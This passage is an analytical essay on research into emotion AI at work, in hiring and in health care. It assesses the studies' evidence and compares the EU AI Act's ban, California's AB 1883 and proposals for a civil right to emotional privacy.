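*Surveilling Suitability*, an independent 2026 paper by Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues, examined how people with disabilities view AI hiring interviews. Participants raised similar concerns, including discrimination, autonomy and privacy. According to a summary on the accessibility website A11y Paradise, the 19 participants had a wide range of disabilities, and nine had taken such an interview. Some felt coerced into consenting. The researchers come from other universities, so the agreement is not just a product of Andalibi's methods, though this sample is also small.

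Some of the dislike may be for AI interviews in general rather than emotion AI. *Kick robots away with heart and head* reports a laboratory experiment and a scenario experiment by researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University, in which AI interviews made employers less attractive to job seekers by provoking negative emotions and reducing trust. The laboratory experiment used FaceReader, a program that infers emotions from faces, so that part of the result depends on whether software can do this.

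In a larger experiment, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 3,000 job applicants to recorded audio or video interviews, live online interviews or a control group. Random assignment lets researchers measure how an interview format affects applicants, beyond what applicants perceive or expect. The experiment isn't about emotion AI specifically, but a similar design could compare applicants who are scored on emotion by software with applicants who aren't.

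### From expected harm to actual harm

Critics can object that people often behave differently in real life than they predict in a survey. Corvite and colleagues reply that earlier research found people tend to act much as they say they would in vignettes. They also argue that the objection misses their purpose, which was to learn about attitudes. The second reply is fair, but it limits what the survey can prove. If half the participants expect to lose privacy, that shows the worry is widespread, but it doesn't show how often employers misuse the data.

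Workers' expectations are better evidence for some harms than for others. People can judge reasonably well what would make them anxious, and other research supports them. Corvite and colleagues cite studies in which ordinary workplace surveillance damaged workers' well-being, and others that link emotional labor to burnout and stress. They also cite workplace research in which the software's output didn't always match people's own reports of their emotions, so the fear of false inferences has some basis. The evidence for unjust dismissals is a few workers' accounts. Finding out how common such dismissals are would require employers' records or a comparison of similar workplaces with and without emotion AI.

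The vignettes may also have influenced the answers. All 14 purposes came from uses that people might consider beneficial, and several of the benefits participants named closely match them. Corvite and colleagues acknowledge that this could have made participants more positive, which would make it more striking that a third still saw no benefit. They add that participants may instead have found the scenarios controversial and reacted negatively. Because the employer ran the program in every vignette, the survey offers little evidence about tools that report only to the worker.

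Online recruitment is another limitation. Prolific didn't match the representative sample to the population by occupation, and the researchers didn't ask about industry. About 100 of the 395 participants were not in the paid workforce. Corvite and colleagues argue that anyone could become a data subject and that most participants were current, former or future employees, but they don't claim that the sample represents workers as a whole.

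Roemmich and colleagues make a similar concession about their 15 interviews, but they point out that workers with and without experience of emotion AI raised much the same themes. This suggests that the nine who only imagined it described realistic problems, though the evidence is weak because both groups could share a general distrust of employers. An independent survey on video analytics, which Roemmich and colleagues cite, does suggest that inferring mood adds to that distrust. People were more uncomfortable with software that detected employees' mood to predict productivity than with the average use in the survey.

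### What accurate software would leave unsolved

Corvite and colleagues expect some harms to remain even if emotion AI became accurate and unbiased. If a system always identified a worker's feelings correctly, whatever her race, gender or health, she would lose more privacy than she does now, because her employer would know her feelings rather than guess at them. Her emotional labor could also grow, since acting polite would no longer be enough. Her employer would know much more about her than she knew about her employer, and could use this when deciding on pay or dismissal.

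Several participants worried about problems that emotion AI could cause even when it is accurate. A Black woman with several mental health conditions feared that her employer would discriminate against her if the technology correctly identified them, even though such discrimination is illegal. Another woman thought that an accurate system might make people aware of their feelings at an inconvenient moment at work.

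The argument doesn't apply to every harm in the studies. Better accuracy would reduce misdiagnoses and give the team lead with the stern face less to fear. Removing bias would help workers whose faces the software misreads because of their race. More than a third of survey participants worried about false inferences, so improving accuracy would address a common concern.

The argument also doesn't prove that accurate emotion AI would do more harm than good, since greater accuracy would increase its benefits too. The team lead, who worked around dangerous machinery, thought that detecting fatigue could prevent accidents. Whether the technology helps or harms workers depends largely on what employers want. Corvite and colleagues draw on the computer scientist Kentaro Toyama's theory that technology amplifies the intentions of the people and institutions that use it. They believe companies generally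 lack the will to put workers' well-being first, so they expect emotion AI to make existing injustices worse. By the same theory, an employer that cared about its staff could use the technology to help them, and many hopeful participants attached that condition to their answers.

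## Other settings and the rules Andalibi proposes

Hospitals, car makers and toy companies might also use emotion AI. Their aims differ from those of employers, and people may trust them more or less. Andalibi studies these settings in her more recent work and has proposed rules that would cover them.

### Public comfort in eleven settings

For *Public Perceptions About Emotion AI Use Across Contexts in the United States* (2025), Andalibi and Alexis Shore Ingber asked nearly 600 people how comfortable they were with emotion AI in eleven settings. The University of Michigan School of Information reported that comfort was low in all of them, so the objections in the workplace studies are not only about employers. Comfort was highest for health care, though not as high as proponents' frequent praise for the technology's uses there might suggest. People were particularly uneasy about its use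 in social media, job interviews and consumer research. They were somewhat more comfortable with software that detects happiness or surprise.

The university reported that minorities and people with disabilities were significantly less comfortable with emotion AI than others. But it also reported that people of color were generally more comfortable with it than white people, except in public spaces and job interviews. The claim about minorities therefore can't be true of race in most of the settings.

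People of color were the more comfortable group in most settings, despite the racial bias in facial analysis software that Boyd and Andalibi describe. This suggests that discomfort is not a reliable measure of danger. Some people of color may not have heard of this bias, and others may expect software to treat them more fairly than people do.

A comfort rating records how someone feels about an imagined use. It can help a hospital predict whether patients will object to a tool, but not whether the tool would harm them or improve their care. The settings are also broad, so emotion AI in health care could mean an aid for therapists or a screening tool for insurers, and a person might accept one and reject the other.

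### Kinds of data and who receives the results

*Distinguishing Emotion AI* (2025) examines some of these details. *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the paper by the consulting vendor Own Your AI, gives average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, of how sensitive people consider eleven kinds of input data. Precise location came first at 5.68, followed by spoken words at 5.55. Digital communications averaged 5.46, facial expressions 5.44 and written words 5.32, while general data about a person's surroundings came last at 4.78. These figures are second-hand, so differences of a tenth of a point deserve little weight, but they give little sign that people mind cameras much more than software that reads their messages.

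Participants were most concerned about powerful recipients, such as future employers, government bodies and data brokers. Concern about data brokers, which trade in personal information, averaged 5.35 out of 7. Participants viewed emotion AI 1.49 points more negatively than AI in general, which suggests that their views did not simply reflect a general dislike of AI.

According to the same summary, neurodivergent participants rated every kind of data in the group comparison as more sensitive than neurotypical participants did. Gender minorities rated several kinds, including faces and spoken words, as more sensitive than cisgender men did. This is a problem for developers who hope to reduce bias by collecting more data from underrepresented groups, because some of those groups are especially reluctant to provide it.

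### Patients and emotion AI

Roemmich and Andalibi compared work and health care directly in *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*. They used 56 vignettes, one for each combination of setting, type of data (faces, or text and voice) and purpose (14 in all). Their participants were 300 adults in a representative sample and 385 people from minoritized groups. This design lets researchers see how much the setting matters when the type of data stays the same. All the purposes were supposed to benefit the worker or patient, so the low ratings that Roemmich reported in her dissertation were not a reaction to openly hostile uses.

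In a 2024 study, Karizat, Vinson, Parthasarathy and Andalibi analyzed patent applications for emotion AI that would monitor or detect mental health conditions. They treated the applications as evidence of a "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared picture of the future that people expect a technology to bring about.

Andalibi drew on this study in her Interactions essay. Proponents of emotion AI in health care promise better diagnosis without the provider's bias, easier communication with patients, and improved care and well-being. She warned that patients could still be harmed, for instance by losing influence over decisions about their care. If a patient says her medication is working but software classifies her voice as depressed, a doctor who trusts the software may change the prescription anyway. The study can identify such a risk but cannot measure how often doctors would act this way.

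Roemmich, Corvite and colleagues were similarly critical in their 2024 analysis of survey answers, *Emotion AI Use in U.S. Mental Healthcare: Potentially Unjust and Techno-Solutionist*.

### What the EU prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits companies from selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except systems intended for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble bases the ban partly on doubts about the science of emotion recognition, including its limited reliability and poor performance across cultures and situations, and partly on the imbalance of power at work and in education. Better technology could weaken the scientific objection but would not change the imbalance of power.

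The ban began to apply on 2 February 2025, a month before Andalibi's essay appeared. She wrote in the essay that it took effect on 1 August 2024, which is when the Act entered into force. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or heartbeat. The ban itself doesn't mention biometric data, but the European Commission's guidelines limit it to systems that use such data, and so exclude written text. *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition Under EU AI Act*, by the US privacy organization EPIC, counts text among the sources emotion recognition systems use. An employer in the EU could therefore avoid the ban by analyzing workers' emails instead of their faces, though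 data protection law would still apply.

The preamble also says that physical states such as pain and fatigue are not emotions, so employers can still use software that detects drowsy drivers. The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly. In its guidelines, it doesn't accept general monitoring of stress or burnout as a medical reason, which rules out many of the well-being tools that proponents favor. It also extends the ban to recruitment.

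Outside work and education, the Act generally permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, which brings duties such as testing, documentation and human oversight. Organizations must also tell the people they use it on. A call center can thus track anger in its customers' voices, but not in its agents'. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them for systems like these until as late as December 2027.

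### Andalibi's proposals for the United States

Andalibi argues in the essay that the US should follow the EU and go further. She cites a forecast that the market will grow to $446.6 billion by 2032, but that figure is for affective computing, a broader field. *The Price of Emotion* (Kempe, 2024), a lawyer's survey of the field, cites $13.8 billion for emotional AI in the same year. Because these figures differ 32-fold, market forecasts are a poor guide to how urgent regulation is. The stronger argument for acting early is that a technology is harder to remove once organizations depend on it.

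Privacy laws often set stricter rules for sensitive information, such as medical records. Andalibi wants emotion data to count as sensitive too, whether a person states a feeling outright ("I am sad") or a company infers it, for example from posts about depression that the person liked. She would include emotion data that doesn't identify anyone.

Andalibi is partly concerned about manipulation. In *Andalibi: Emotion recognition can pose harms to users, workers* (Hindi, 2025), she describes a platform that infers, correctly or not, that someone is depressed and shows them advertisements for products that may not help. Kempe imagines an online shop that tracks a customer's face and eye movements and steers her toward more expensive gifts. The shop doesn't need her name to do this, which is a good reason for rules to cover data that doesn't identify her. *On manipulation by emotional AI*, a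 survey of 2,068 UK adults, defines manipulation as a denial of autonomy, meaning the freedom to choose, reflect and deliberate. An inference can deny someone this freedom even if it is false.

The main difficulty is that almost anything a person does online could reveal something about her mood, including the music she plays and how fast she types. If the law treated all of this as sensitive, companies might ask for consent so often that people would stop reading the requests. A narrower rule could apply only when a company uses data to infer an emotion, and then cover both the inference and the data behind it. This would fit the distinction Chowdhary and colleagues draw between input and output data. It would still do little for employees if the law let employers rely on consent, since many employees can't safely refuse.

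**Andalibi proposes making privacy over affect a civil right.** She builds on Danielle Citron's argument for a civil right to intimate privacy, which covers people's bodies, health, identities and relationships, and would add their emotions. She says it is still unclear how people could give meaningful consent to emotion AI, and a civil right could help because it need not depend on consent. A US employer can't make applicants sign away their protection from race discrimination, and lawmakers could protect emotional privacy in the same way.

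Emine Akar takes a similar position in the Institute for the Future of Work's *When machines misread our feelings* (2025). She argues for a right to keep one's emotional life free from unwanted observation, interpretation or interference, which would include a right to remain "emotionally opaque".

A right this broad would be hard to enforce, because people interpret each other's feelings all the time. A manager who notices that an employee looks upset and asks what is wrong has interpreted her emotions, perhaps against her wishes. Lawmakers would have to explain why software is different, and could point to constant monitoring, permanent records and the number of people one system can judge. A US law might also be challenged on free speech grounds. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court said that creating and sharing information is speech, and a company could argue that this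 covers its inferences. A law that regulates how employers treat their staff would probably be easier to defend than a general limit on drawing conclusions about people.

Andalibi wants rules on emotion AI to go beyond workplaces and education. She considers the EU's attention to the technology "well justified and commendable" but thinks it neglects other high-stakes settings, especially health care. The Harvard Kennedy School Student Policy Review's *George Orwell's Dystopian World is Coming to Life* also calls the EU's rules insufficient. The low comfort ratings outside the workplace give lawmakers a reason to look at these settings, though the EU already regulates them to some extent through its high-risk rules.

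The case for a ban is weaker in medicine than at work. Therapists have to assess how their patients feel, and patients usually want them to. If a tool could reliably warn that someone was becoming suicidal, banning it might lead to preventable deaths. Andalibi asks only that regulation "consider" more settings, which could mean rules short of a ban. Clinical trials could test whether a particular tool helps patients, measuring both their health and how much say they have in their treatment.

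**Require evidence from patent applicants.** The US Patent and Trademark Office grants a patent if an invention is new, useful and not obvious. Andalibi would expand the test of usefulness, for example by making applicants show how they evaluated the technology, on which populations and with what results. She also wants the office to regulate these evaluations and require them before the technology is deployed, much as the Food and Drug Administration requires evidence about drugs. Applicants currently disclose much less, and many of those in Boyd and Andalibi's study didn't describe their training data.

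This proposal has the most serious practical problem, because a patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, but nobody needs one to sell a product. If the office rejected an application for emotion AI, the applicant and its competitors could still sell the software. Inventors also tend to file early, often before they have anything to test on a large population. US courts have also kept patents separate from product safety. A federal appeals court held in *In re Brana* (1995) that a drug doesn't need FDA approval to count as useful under patent law. Requiring applicants to disclose any tests they have done would be more realistic, but a regulator with authority over the products would be better placed to demand audits before deployment.

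### California's law and the federal position

Since Andalibi wrote the essay, California has adopted a workplace ban. Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Assembly Bill No. 1883* (California Legislature, 2026) on 30 September 2026, and under the state's usual rule it would take effect on 1 January 2027. It bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognize, infer or predict employees' emotional states, or to collect data from their nervous systems, according to *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work* (Santiago, 2026). The law covers private companies, public employers and labor contractors. Employers can still use AI surveillance for safety, and the law narrowly exempts some federal aviation, space, defense and security work.

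The definition of a surveillance tool includes systems that collect employees' communications, so the law seems to cover software that infers emotions from emails or chat messages, which the EU's guidelines leave out. But Santiago describes the law as protecting employees, so it may not help job applicants, whom the EU's guidelines include.

Enforcement is much weaker than in the EU. Penalties are at most $500 per violation, although courts can also order an employer to stop and can award punitive damages. If a court counted each of a call center's 1,000 agents as one violation, the penalty could reach $500,000, which might not deter a large company. The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *AB 1883* (2026) describes an earlier version of the bill that would have let workers sue and would have barred tools that infer a worker's legally protected status or activities. Senate amendments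 removed the right to sue, according to the *Bill Tracker* of the California Hospital Association, which represents employers and opposed the bill. Workers will now depend on the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors to bring cases.

The US still has no federal law aimed specifically at emotion AI. In April 2026, House Republicans introduced two data privacy bills to create a single national standard, according to Tech Policy Press' *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Industry praised the plan, while state lawmakers and civil society groups criticized it. A national standard could protect people in states without privacy laws, but it could also prevent states from setting stricter rules.

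California's law is close to what Andalibi has argued for, and the privacy committee's reasoning resembles hers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026) begins from the view that people shouldn't have to trade their privacy for a job. Unions and privacy groups have long made the same argument, so the resemblance doesn't establish that she influenced the law. Her documented contact with policymakers is more limited. Digital Futures lists citations in numerous policy documents and invited remarks at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law. HR Dive, a trade publication, quoted her March 2025 essay in its report on the California bill, but that isn't evidence that legislators used her research.

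### Safeguards, bans and refusal

Lawmakers and organizations have three broad options, which they can combine.

| Option | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permit with safeguards | The EU's rules for high-risk systems | People may be unable to refuse, and accurate inferences can still hurt them |
| Prohibit in named settings | The EU and California bans at work | Uses just outside the definitions remain legal |
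| Decline to adopt | An employer that decides not to buy the software | It protects people only where the organization is willing |

Another of California's new workplace laws, Senate Bill 947, prohibits employers from punishing or firing someone based solely on an automated system, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with other relevant information. This would help a worker whose neutral expression the software had misread as anger. It might not have helped the pregnant worker in the 2023 interviews, because she was in a low mood and her manager could have found other evidence of it. A ban on inferring her emotions would have addressed the problem earlier.

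Roemmich and colleagues urged organizations to consider not using emotion AI at all. An employer can do this without waiting for a law, and can also rule out text analysis, use on job applicants and anything else that a legal definition omits. In her essay, Andalibi suggests questions to ask before buying, including whether emotion AI is really the solution to the problem, whether anyone has reliably audited the product for bias, and what kind of culture its use would create. She admits that companies may fear looking less competitive without it. The people who most need protection are also the least likely to get it from voluntary refusal, because an employer that wants to use emotions against its staff is unlikely to give up the software by choice.

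The evidence supports banning emotion AI at work, with a narrow safety exception. Employees often can't refuse monitoring, and the person who receives the results may control their pay. Allowing it with safeguards is easier to defend in health care, if a patient can refuse without losing treatment and the results stay with clinicians who have a duty to act in her interest. If the results went to her insurer or employer, she would face much the same risks as a monitored worker.
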